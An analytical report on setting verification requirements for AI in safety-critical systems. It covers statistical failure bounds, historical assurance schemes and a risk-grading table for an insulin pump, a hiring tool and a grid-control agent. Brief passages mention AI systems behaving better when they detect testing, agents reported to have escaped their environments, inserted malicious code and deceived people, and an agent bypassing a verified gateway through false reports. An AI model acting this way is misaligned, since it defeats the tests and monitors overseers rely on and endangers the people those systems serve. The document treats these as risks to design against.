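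Some tests take much less than an hour. A processor that classifies 1,000 images a second could process 4.6 billion in 53 days. That is realistic for altered copies of one image, since a computer can generate them and the right label is already known. For new images, somebody would have to collect and label all 4.6 billion. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment, and whatever judges the answers, can be trusted.

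### Rates per hour and rates per input

A failure rate means little without a unit. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set risk thresholds for advanced AI, and gives 1 in 100,000 as an illustration for AI-enabled biological weapons. That threshold would be a very different rule if it applied to each year rather than to each conversation.

Levy and Perl's main example, a car's emergency braking system, has this problem. They set δ at 10^-9 per hour of operation, but RoMA calculates a probability per altered image. If the camera takes 10 images a second, the system handles 36,000 an hour, so the limit for each image would have to be about 2.8 × 10^-14. A developer who showed a failure rate of 10^-9 per image would have shown a rate of only about one failure per 28,000 hours.

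Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, do the same conversion for aircraft. At 10 inputs a second, a 10^-9 chance of failure on a ten-hour flight allows a 2.78 × 10^-15 chance of failure per input.

These conversions assume that each input fails independently, but glare can blind a car's camera for several seconds, so that it fails on many consecutive images. Missing a pedestrian in a single image may also do no harm if the car detects the person a tenth of a second later. A better measure is how often the car fails to brake when it should. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of measure, a rate of failure "on demand", for systems that act only in an emergency.

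The braking example sensibly divides the permitted risk among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. It is a design with no measured results, because Levy and Perl didn't test a network.

### Where aviation's 10^-9 comes from

The usual derivation of 10^-9 starts from the historical rate of serious accidents, about one per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those came from system failures, so regulators allowed new designs one accident per ten million hours from that cause. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, which leaves 10^-9 per hour for each. This is a reasonable goal, since by Littlewood and Strigini's figures a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would then have about a one in ten chance of suffering a given failure at least once in 30 years.

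Nobody flies an aircraft long enough to demonstrate that a system's chance of failure is 10^-9 per ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated that a single copy of such a system would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

For hardware, engineers can calculate a system's failure rate from the measured failure rates of its parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This doesn't work for software, because every copy of a program has the same faults. Separately written versions help less than independent parts do, because they can fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs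 and failed together much more often than independence would predict.

Aviation therefore treats software differently. Littlewood and Strigini describe the 10^-9 requirement as "excluding software faults", and the industry's software guidelines at the time, DO-178A, set no failure rate because no available method could establish one with enough confidence. Developers presented evidence that they had followed good practice. *Design for Validation* reports that even after Britain's aviation authority had certified the Airbus A320, the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

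Littlewood and Strigini found this unsatisfactory, arguing that if 10^-9 comes from an analysis of risk, it should cover catastrophes from every cause. Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, but they would require AI developers to use sampling to show a rate that DO-178A did not require flight software developers to show at all.

More modest targets are testable. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which nobody could assume a failure rate better than 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software. A plant that needed a lower rate had to add separate protection. Demonstrating a rate of 10^-4 takes 46,050 simulated emergencies without a failure, which is expensive but possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is practical in some cases,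 and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### What breaks a statistical bound

A bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample. For gRoMA's aeroplane category, Levy and colleagues used pictures of one airliner, the A320-200, which also appears in the training data. Aeroplanes got the highest score of any category, as the team had expected, but that score is weak evidence about biplanes.

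A change in use has the same effect. Suppose a braking system misses one pedestrian in 100,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night. Daytime tests would support the lower rate. The true rate is about six times higher for a driver who meets 5 percent of pedestrians at night, and a hundred times higher for a taxi that works only at night. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Levy and Perl would require a new test whenever the system or its use changes materially, which takes fairly little work because the tester only needs to run the system.

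A low failure rate offers little protection against an attacker. Random requests would trigger the infusion pump's overflow fault at most about twice in 100 million, but an attacker who knows of the fault can trigger it with a single request. Levy and Katz limit RoMA to accidental variation, arguing that widely deployed systems are more likely to encounter random disturbances than deliberate attacks. A RoMA certificate could therefore support compliance with Article 15's requirements on errors and faults, but not with those on adversarial examples.

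The system can also invalidate the sample by behaving better in tests than in use. *Affirmative safety* cites evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

### Combining a proof with a bound

Sampling can extend a proof about specific inputs to a statistical claim about new ones. A verifier proved that 6,604 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images keep their correct label under any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. If those images are a random sample of what customers will send, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points. The assessor can then claim, with 99 percent confidence, that at least 64.5 percent of customers' images will also keep their correct label under any such change. Unlike RoMA's scores, this claim covers deliberate attacks as well as noise, provided the changes stay within 2/255. The statistical uncertainty is only about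 which images customers send, because the proof covers every change within that limit.

A proof can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a proof rules out failure for every input within certain ranges, and a runtime monitor finds that 300 of 10,000 representative decisions involve an input outside those ranges. With 99 percent confidence, at most 3.5 percent of all decisions involve such an input. If the system then passes 459 tests on these inputs, its failure rate on them is below 1 percent, also with 99 percent confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives an overall failure rate below 0.035 percent, with confidence reduced to 98 percent because either bound could be wrong. Without the proof, the same claim would take about 11,200 tests, and each test requires someone to know the right answer, which the monitor's log does not.

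Both calculations assume the proof is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest treating a proof as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate.

Suppose tests of the insulin pump with a proved cap show that its AI model requests too much insulin at most once in 1,000 requests, and the authority judges that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the capping program has a fault, such as losing its record when the battery is changed. Even if a faulty program let every excessive request through, the probability of an excessive dose would be at most 1 in 100,000 per request. Multiplying the two figures is sound because the capping program either has a fault or doesn't before any request arrives. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs would be wrong, because both may fail on the same difficult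 inputs. Even for the pump, the calculation would be unsound if one mistake could affect both pieces of evidence, for instance if the testers and the programmers had both misread the limit.

The authority shouldn't present 1 in 100,000 as the rate at which patients will receive overdoses, because every pump contains the same program. There is a 99 percent chance that the cap works in all of them, and a 1 percent chance that it fails in all of them. Each pump handles 288 requests a day, so if the cap fails, each patient could get too much insulin as often as every three or four days.

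The 1 in 100 figure is also a judgement rather than a measured rate. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three verified systems they examined, so 1 in 100 would be optimistic for a proof that nobody has checked against the deployed system.

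## How earlier regulators graded the demand for proof

Regulators first tied formal methods to grades of risk in the 1980s. Their schemes define assurance levels, which set how strong the evidence for a system must be. The schemes differ in what must be formal at each level and in whether a developer may choose another method.

| Scheme | Grades, lowest to highest | Where formal work comes in | Status in December 2026 |
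|---|---|---|---|
| US Orange Book (1983, 1985) | D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3, A1 | B2: a formal model of the security policy. A1: also a formal design specification, with proofs | Withdrawn |
| Common Criteria (1990s) | EAL1 to EAL7 | EAL5: a semiformal design. EAL6: also a formal policy model. EAL7: also a formal design | In use |
| UK Defence Standard 00-55 (1991) | Safety integrity levels 1 to 4 | Compulsory for safety-critical software | Rewritten without that rule |
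| IEC 61508, industrial safety (1998) | Safety integrity levels 1 to 4 | "Recommended" at levels 2 and 3, "highly recommended" at 4 | In use |
| EN 50128, railways (2001) | Safety integrity levels 0 to 4 | "Recommended" at levels 1 and 2, "highly recommended" at 3 and 4 | Succeeded by EN 50716 |
| DO-178C with DO-333, aviation (2011) | E, D, C, B, A | Never compulsory, but may replace some tests | In use |

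A semiformal description uses a restricted notation with defined meanings. In a formal description, those meanings are mathematical, so engineers can use the description in proofs.

### The Orange Book and class A1

The US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover, to grade computers that hold secret data. Class C2 required individual logins and a record of who did what. Higher classes also required stricter separation between users with different clearances.

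Class A1 required the same security functions as B3 but better evidence that they worked. The vendor had to write a formal specification of the design, show with a mixture of formal and informal arguments that it obeyed the security policy, and use formal methods to look for covert channels, which are hidden ways to leak data. The vendor could still argue informally that the code matched the specification, so an A1 certificate covered a verified design but not a verified program.

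Regulators wanted more than tests because tests would probably miss sabotage such as a trap door. In the early 1970s, evaluators attacked Multics, an operating system that was more secure than its contemporaries. Karger and Schell (2002) write in *Thirty Years Later* that the individual flaws mattered much less than the demonstration that malicious software, such as a trap door, could subvert the system's protection.

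Very few products reached A1. The first, in the mid-1980s, was Honeywell's SCOMP, a small secure operating system with its own hardware. Later ones included a secure network from Boeing and a network processor from Gemini Computers.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then one of the largest computer makers, tried to build an A1 system for ordinary customers. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues) describes a kernel that ran several virtual machines on one VAX computer and controlled what they could share. Customers could keep DEC's standard operating systems and their existing applications. DEC worked on the kernel for most of the 1980s, field-tested it in 1989 and cancelled it in 1990. Few customers had committed to buying it, and American export controls on highly rated systems would have prevented DEC from selling it in much of the foreign market.

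Neither reason had to do with the quality of the proofs. The design was also still of interest two decades later, when *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) examined it. But while a 1987 government policy had directed agencies to reach C2 within five years, no comparable policy created a market for A1.

### Common Criteria certificates and their assumptions

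In the 1990s, the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408. A vendor pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate a product, and a national authority issues the certificate. Even at EAL7, the highest evaluation assurance level, the formal work stops at the design, as it did at A1.

Each certificate applies to a "target of evaluation", an exact version of a product in a stated configuration. A document called the security target lists the threats the product should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against a set of requirements that assumed well-managed users who were not hostile. Most buyers connected it to the internet, where that assumption was false, so the certificate was accurate but did not cover how they used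 the product.

The level also measures only the evidence for a security claim, so a vendor can reach EAL7 with a very modest one. One of the few products to do so is a data diode from the Dutch company Fox-IT, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. That is about as simple as a security property can be, though it is useful for a power station that needs to send out readings without letting commands in.

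More complicated software has come close. Green Hills Software (2025) advertises its separation kernel, which keeps programs on one processor apart, as certified to EAL6+ and to aviation's level A, and suggests using it to isolate AI applications. This is the vendor's own claim, but an earlier version did receive an EAL6+ certificate in 2008, on one named processor board.

Smart cards are the main commercial success at the upper levels. Chips for bank cards and passports routinely hold EAL5 or EAL6 certificates because the banks and governments that buy them ask for them. Elsewhere the trend has been downwards. Since 2014, the countries in the worldwide recognition agreement have automatically accepted each other's certificates only up to EAL2, or EAL4 for products that follow a jointly agreed set of requirements. The European Union's version of the scheme, in force since 2025, has two grades,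 "substantial" and "high". A product's grade depends on how strong an attacker the laboratory simulates, not on how formal the design documents are.

### Defence Standard 00-55 and SHOLIS

The British Ministry of Defence went further than either security scheme. Its interim Defence Standard 00-55 made formal methods compulsory "in a large, influential UK industrial sector" (Bradley, 1993, *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*). Suppliers of safety-critical software had to write a formal specification and a formal design, then give formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. Many said this was unrealistic. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes the standard as a forum for the "fears and aspirations" of the country's safety engineers.

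The SHOLIS project shows what compliance involved. SHOLIS is an information system that tells a ship's crew whether conditions are safe for a helicopter to take off or land, and sounds an alarm when they are not. King, Hammond and colleagues believe the project was the first completed under the 1991 standard (*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*). Engineers at the contractor, Praxis, wrote the specification in a mathematical notation called Z and the program in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. They proved about 150 statements about the specification by hand, in 500 pages of proofs. Their tools also generated about 9,000 conditions that the code had to satisfy, and proved 6,800 of them automatically.

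The whole project took 19 person-years. In *The Value of Verification*, an earlier account by King and the same team, they broke down the effort and the faults by phase:

| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
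| Unit tests | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |

The proofs about the specification found as many faults as the unit tests, in about six months of work instead of nearly five years. The proofs came first, when there were more faults left to find, but that can't explain the whole difference. After two teams had reviewed the specification, the provers found 50 faults in it, while another team writing test cases from it over the same period, with similar effort, found four.

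The faults suggest why proof did so well. King and colleagues classify 32 that engineers found while checking when each operation could run. In 22, the specification contradicted itself, missed a case or ignored the order of events. In the other ten, the statement to be proved was true, and the engineer noticed a mistake only because constructing a proof by hand requires close reading. If an AI model found the proof by itself, no one would notice such mistakes this way.

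Testing still caught errors that proof did not. Unit tests found faults in two critical calculations where the proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. System tests mostly exposed mistakes in the requirements that had carried over into the specification, or requirements that the specification misstated. The compiler's optimizer also had a bug, so the team turned optimization off.

This was one project with 330 faults, the team had not analysed how serious they were, and three of the paper's four authors worked for Praxis. Still, it shows that compliance was possible, even with the equipment of the time. Chapman (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, recalls that the whole company shared the single-core workstation that ran the proofs.

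The UK Ministry of Defence (1997) reissued its standard 00-55 to cover all safety-related software, with separate provisions for different integrity levels. In 2005, a new issue of the companion standard, 00-56, stopped prescribing methods. Suppliers had to present a safety case but could choose their own evidence. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues) reports that the next issue of 00-56 called for diverse evidence and tied the argument to a defined purpose and environment. The ministry kept the old 00-55 only to maintain equipment already in service, according to a catalogue note from Intertek Inform.

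The change made commercial off-the-shelf components easier to use. A supplier that buys an operating system usually can't obtain a formal specification for it, and may not see the source code. That was a serious obstacle under the old rule, but a safety case can rely on the component's service record or on isolating it from critical functions. The ministry later revived the number 00-55 for a standard on "programmable elements", but it kept the goal-based approach, as its bulletin on the companion standard's sixth issue confirms.

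### IEC 61508 and the Paris Métro

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants. It lists techniques for each stage of development and marks how strongly it recommends each one at each safety integrity level. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique must explain why and say what replaces it. The railway standard EN 50128 works similarly, and some of the technique combinations it approves for the highest levels don't include formal proof. A supplier can therefore satisfy either standard without formal proof.

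The best-known railway proof was done because a buyer wanted it. Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 without drivers, so software has to keep the trains apart. The operator, RATP, had already insisted on formal checks for an earlier signalling system. For Line 14, RATP's supplier, Matra Transport, used the B method. Engineers start from an abstract model of the safety rules, add detail in steps, and prove that each step preserves what the previous one established. A translator then turns the final model into Ada code.

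Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the B method, later published the figures. The model had 115,000 lines and produced 86,000 lines of Ada. Tools found 92 percent of the 27,800 proofs it needed, and the rest took people about seven months of work. The driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport needed 43,610 proofs, but the manual ones took under five months of work.

Matra skipped unit tests for the proved software and reported no bugs in it, either in later testing or in service. The proofs held only if the computer executed the code correctly, so the trains also use a coding technique that detects processor errors and stops the train. All this is easier for trains on a fixed track than it would be elsewhere, because the rule against entering an occupied section has hardly changed in a century and stopping is nearly always safe.

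### Proof in place of tests in aviation

DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, sets five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or none (E). Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. The objectives concern how people specify, write and check the software, which the 10^-9 target does not cover.

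The DO-333 supplement lets developers meet some of the verification objectives by proof. They must show that the method is sound, justify each assumption, and still run some tests on the real hardware.

Replacing tests with proof removes a safeguard that aviation relies on. Test teams measure structural coverage, the share of the program that their tests have exercised. Code that the tests never reach may be unnecessary or missing from the requirements. Proofs don't provide this measurement, so DO-333 asks for other evidence that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. Galloway and Paige's *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards* offers a template for arguing that such a substitution is justified and applies it to CLawZ, a proof toolset.

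Before DO-333 existed, Airbus replaced unit tests for some of the A380's software with proofs that individual functions met their specifications. The authorities accepted this under the previous edition of the standard.

### Extending aviation's rules to neural networks

Structural coverage does not work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace manufacturers, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage. Tracing code to a requirement also fails because nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves.

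EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has responded with "learning assurance", meaning planned checks that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. It sets out the details in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them under supervision. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue for comment in June, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

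EASA grades AI by how much it does without a person, while the older software levels, A to E, are based on the harm a failure could cause. A network that only advises a pilot is at the bottom of the AI scale, but it could still need a high software level if the pilot had no time to notice bad advice.

The concept papers are guidance. Binding rules would come from NPA 2025-07, a rulemaking proposal published in November 2025, which EASA presents as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. Articles 9 and 15 in that section do not apply directly to aircraft, so the duty of robustness will be imposed through EASA's specifications. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but in a conference paper that September, EASA (2026) listed only the first.

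According to the same conference paper, a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This principle helps formal verification, because an AI model that searches for proofs seems to qualify when a proof checker examines every result, although the checker would then need approval.

EASA has not made proof compulsory at any level. In a joint study, the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace argued that formal methods could help meet several objectives in the concept paper, including stability, robustness and intended behaviour. They demonstrated this on their network that estimates the remaining life of bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. They did not recommend particular tools, and they named scaling as an unsolved problem. Cofer's (2023) slides about the project list a commercial goal among others, which was to position Collins as "a tech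 leader in the area".

Collins has since worked on one of the harder objectives in the concept paper, a measurable limit on how badly a network performs on inputs it was not trained on. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, the company describes dividing the input domain into small regions and proving that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one. The guarantee has no statistical uncertainty. The method requires a network with few inputs, known ranges for those inputs, and a correct answer to compare with at every point. It therefore suits a network that replaces an existing calculation, but would not work for one that looks for runways in camera images.

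The FAA, the American regulator, has proceeded case by case. Its first example is another Collins network, which replaces a slower algorithm for suggesting a cruising altitude. Collins and the FAA chose it because a mistake would matter little, since the network is at level D and the pilot makes the decision. They agreed on evidence about the training data, the conditions of use and the test results. The network received no concessions for being a small part of a larger system.

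A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing a standard called ARP6983 / ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That date has slipped to 31 December 2026, according to the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which still lists the standard as a draft. Worked examples and other supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

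According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA will also initially refuse machine learning at those two levels. The older schemes called for proof in the functions where failure would be worst. Aviation regulators currently exclude neural networks from those functions, so they have not yet had to decide whether a proof would be enough to allow them.

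The two regulators also disagree about what counts as good evidence. The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses on how developers work and covers too little about the finished network. It wants requirements for measurable characteristics of each network, such as how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. A verifier can prove a limit on that change. If the FAA's view prevails, formal verification would fit more naturally into the standard than it does into a list of development processes.

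### Why some schemes lasted

The Common Criteria and IEC 61508 are both thriving, though most of the products they cover have no formal proof. Where developers kept using formal proof is therefore more useful to know than whether a scheme survived. They kept using it for driverless trains, some Airbus software and, to a lesser extent, smart cards.

The available figures give little support to the obvious explanation for the failures, that proof was too expensive. Proof took 6.5 percent of the effort on SHOLIS, and the manual proofs for line 14 took seven months on a very large project. But specialists did the work in both cases, and ordinary suppliers might have needed far longer. The figures also leave out what a developer gives up by keeping a design simple enough to verify.

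Compulsion doesn't explain well which schemes succeeded either. Defence Standard 00-55 required suppliers to use formal methods and was replaced, while DO-333 doesn't require them and is still in use. But the A1 rating was voluntary and almost no vendors sought it, whereas RATP could require formal methods by contract and kept getting them. The breadth of the obligation may matter more. RATP was buying one kind of product from a few specialised suppliers, but 00-55 applied to every supplier of safety-critical defence software, including those who built on other companies' components.

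Whether proof replaces other work seems to explain more, as does the number of units that share the cost. Matra and Airbus used proof in place of unit tests, which took a quarter of all effort on SHOLIS. The SHOLIS team did both, and an A1 vendor had to do the formal work on top of everything B3 required. If a high-level evaluation costs $5 million, it adds 5 cents to each of 100 million bank cards, but $50,000 to each of 100 secure computers. A product that stays the same for years also spreads the cost further than an operating system that changes every few months.

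With only six schemes, which differ in many other ways, the comparison can't show which factor was decisive. Trains and smart cards also have simple, stable specifications, which would make proof easier whoever paid for it. SHOLIS also shows a limit to the saving from dropping tests. Its unit tests were poor value on average, but they caught rounding faults in two critical calculations, which the proofs could not have done.

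## Setting verification requirements by level of risk

A drafter who wants stronger evidence for more dangerous AI first has to decide what the grade applies to. It could apply to the whole system, to the use someone makes of it, or to each property separately. Three systems show how much depends on the choice:

- an insulin pump whose doses an AI model chooses;
- a tool that screens job applicants;
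- a general-purpose AI agent that an electricity company has connected to its grid controls.

### Grading systems, uses or properties

The Future of Life Institute assigns a whole system to a tier by counting its strengths in autonomy, generality and intelligence. It argues that the danger lies in the combination, because a system with all three can deceive people and carry out long-term plans. There is also good reason to grade the whole system because it could cause harms that nobody has listed, which a regulator would miss by grading one listed harm at a time.

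But the count doesn't measure the harm a failure would do. FLI puts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in RT1 because it excels at one narrow task. The insulin pump is also narrow but acts on its own, so it falls in RT1 too, even though a wrong dose can kill someone overnight, while a wrong protein shape may waste a week of a chemist's time. A pump that performs as well as an expert moves up to RT2, so the better pump faces stricter requirements.

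The AI Act grades systems by their use, and all three would probably be high-risk, the agent as a safety component of critical infrastructure. Articles 9 and 15 set the same requirements for each, so any finer grading depends on how words such as "appropriate" are read. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets them using the safety engineering principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. On this reading, a system that sorts emergency patients may need a person who can step in at once, while a CV screener may need only periodic audits and a way to override it.

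This is flexible, but the provider itself usually decides what is appropriate. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, point out that this self-assessment applies to points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. A notified body would examine the insulin pump, but the Act would not require anyone outside the company to approve the grid agent.

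The third design grades each property by the harm its failure would cause. Industrial safety engineers already work this way under IEC 61508, which assigns integrity levels to individual safety functions. The pump's hourly insulin limit would get a high grade, and the layout of its monthly report would get a low one.

Grading by property also prevents a good average from hiding a severe failure. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate for companies' AI agents. An agent is approved if it passes at least 95 percent of its test scenarios, needs a person's consent if it passes 80 to 95 percent, and fails below 80 percent. An agent that failed 40 of 1,000 scenarios would be approved even if all 40 ended in a blackout. In a smaller example from their own experience, an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank handled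 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

Somebody has to divide the harm among the properties, though, and for a complicated system that may be the hardest step. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in cars, for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption doesn't hold for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

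The best scheme would probably grade each property on its own, base the choice of properties a developer must address on how the system is used, and have a separate rule for general-purpose systems whose harms nobody can list.

### What goes into a grade

Four inputs determine how strong the evidence should be. The first is severity. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford workshop on advanced AI, recommends stating risk as the chance of a given harm wherever possible. In its example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 5 percent chance might not. For harms that are hard to quantify, such as damage to fundamental rights, it suggests describing representative scenarios and setting the tier by how fully each one occurs.

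Article 7 of the AI Act includes reversibility among the factors the Commission considers when it adds uses to the high-risk list. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Nearly every high-risk use can cause such harm, so this criterion can't separate one use from another. A more useful test compares the time before the harm becomes permanent with the time someone needs to notice and correct it. This would distinguish a rejected job application, which an employer can reconsider a week later, from low blood sugar, which can cause permanent brain damage.

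Exposure is how many people a system affects and how often. Ten thousand pumps that each make 288 decisions a day make 2.88 million in total, so a fault that occurs once in a million decisions would occur about three times a day.

A system's autonomy affects its risk because a person who reviews its actions may catch a mistake. Tuan and Sanyal distinguish four levels, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that reports after it has acted, and require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each level. Human approval should lower the grade only if the person has time to think about each decision, and an operator who must approve 300 switching actions an hour has 12 seconds for each.

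Two further inputs are whether anyone can state the property precisely and whether tools can prove it for a system of this size. These affect what evidence is possible, but neither should lower the grade. If a regulator accepted weaker evidence for networks too large to verify, a developer could avoid the proof by building a larger network.

Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Caputo and colleagues would add safety buffers to keep borderline systems from being placed in too low a tier. The buffers would be larger at higher tiers.

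### A grading table

A drafter could start from four grades:

| Grade | If the property fails | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harm is minor | **Tests suffice**, against thresholds fixed beforehand |
| 2 | People suffer serious harm, but someone can correct it in time | **Statistical bound** on the failure rate, from inputs like those in service |
| 3 | Someone may die or suffer permanent harm before anyone can step in | **Proved monitor**, with a fallback that keeps the system safe |
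| 4 | Many people may die or lose an essential service | **Proof for the deployed code** of every component that enforces the property |

At grade 3, the proof may cover the monitor's design or source code. At grade 4, it must cover both the machine code that runs on the deployed processor and the separation that stops the AI model from bypassing the monitor.

Each grade should also require the evidence from the grades below it. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) ranks evidence on two scales, which shows why a single scale would mislead. Formal proof ranks high on the scale for a system's internal logic, and continuous monitoring in real use ranks highest on the other. A pump with a perfect proof but no patient trial would be strong only on the first.

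Grades 3 and 4 steer developers towards using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment. A technical report from ISO (2024) distinguishes this design from one in which AI is part of the safety function, and engineers can usually prove only the first. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes the same case for cars, with a verifiable monitor that detects when the AI component has failed and triggers a safe state. However, drafters can't copy failure rates from the ISO report because, according to the certification company Nemko, it doesn't link AI to numerical safety integrity levels.

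### The table applied to three systems

| System | Property | Grade | Adequate evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Never more than 2 units in an hour | 3 | Yes, a proof of the capping program |
| Insulin pump | No dose takes glucose below 70 | 3 | In part |
| Hiring tool | Changing the sex field never changes the decision | 2 | Yes, but it protects few applicants |
| Hiring tool | Rejection rates for women and men differ by at most 5 points | 2 | Yes, a statistical bound |
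| Grid agent | No switching action leaves the grid one failure away from overload | 4 | Yes, if every command passes through a verified gateway |
| Grid agent | Never causes a blackout by any route | 4 | No |

The insulin pump's dose cap alone doesn't prevent low glucose, so the manufacturer needs a second monitor. Suppose one unit lowers a patient's glucose by at most 50 milligrams per decilitre. If glucose is 180 and one earlier unit is still working, the monitor can allow 1.2 more units, because 2.2 units would lower glucose by at most 110, leaving it at 70 or above.

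An engineer can prove that the program follows this rule. But the figure of 50 is an assumption about the patient, and exercise can make it wrong, so the manufacturer also needs a trial. To show with 99 percent confidence that severe low glucose happens less than once in ten patient-years, the trial must cover about 46 patient-years without a case, for example 92 patients for six months.

If some patients respond too unpredictably, the authority can approve the pump only for the others. Refusing to approve it for anyone would also lead to deaths if patients who choose their own doses make more mistakes than the pump does. Caputo and colleagues want regulators to count such benefits, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet measure them well enough to weigh them against the risks of advanced AI.

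Proof adds little for the hiring tool, because the property that matters concerns a whole group of applicants. If the measured difference in rejection rates is 3 points, the provider can allow for a sampling error of at most 2 points and stay within the limit of 5. With Hoeffding's inequality and 99 percent confidence, that takes a sample of about 11,500 women and as many men.

A drafter who followed Article 7 and treated harm to rights as irreversible would put this tool in grade 3, which requires a proved monitor. The monitor would have nothing to enforce, because no single rejection shows a difference between groups.

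An outside audit would help applicants more. Berendt and colleagues cite a lawsuit over Workday's screening software, in which an American court allowed applicants to pursue an age discrimination claim together. The ruling didn't settle whether the software discriminates, but outsiders raised the issue, which Berendt and colleagues say internal checks had not disclosed. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to such tools without a new law.

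**The grid agent.** Power companies have used statistical models for years. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance from agencies in seven countries, focuses on language models and agents because connecting these to industrial controls raises more complex safety and security questions.

One part of the problem is well suited to formal proof. Suppose a grid has three identical lines that can each carry 100 megawatts. A gateway lets the agent switch one off only if the grid could then survive the loss of another. When the lines carry 90 megawatts in total, the gateway allows the switch-off because the last line could carry all 90. At 150 megawatts, it blocks the request. Engineers could prove that the gateway follows this rule for every request, assuming the readings are right and nothing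 else controls the switches.

Even then, a refusal is not always safe. If a storm has taken out two lines, somebody may have to disconnect customers quickly to save the third, so the company must keep its existing protection equipment and human operators.

The agent could also cause a blackout in ways the gateway doesn't cover, such as sending an engineer a false report or altering software in another department. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has pointed to agents that in the summer of 2026 escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. Nobody can list every such route, and no sample of tests could show that a capable agent will never find one.

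The authority can then narrow the use, so that the agent reads data and drafts switching plans but has no connection to the controls or to other staff. It can add monitors on the remaining routes, which helps only with the routes somebody has thought of. Or it can refuse approval.

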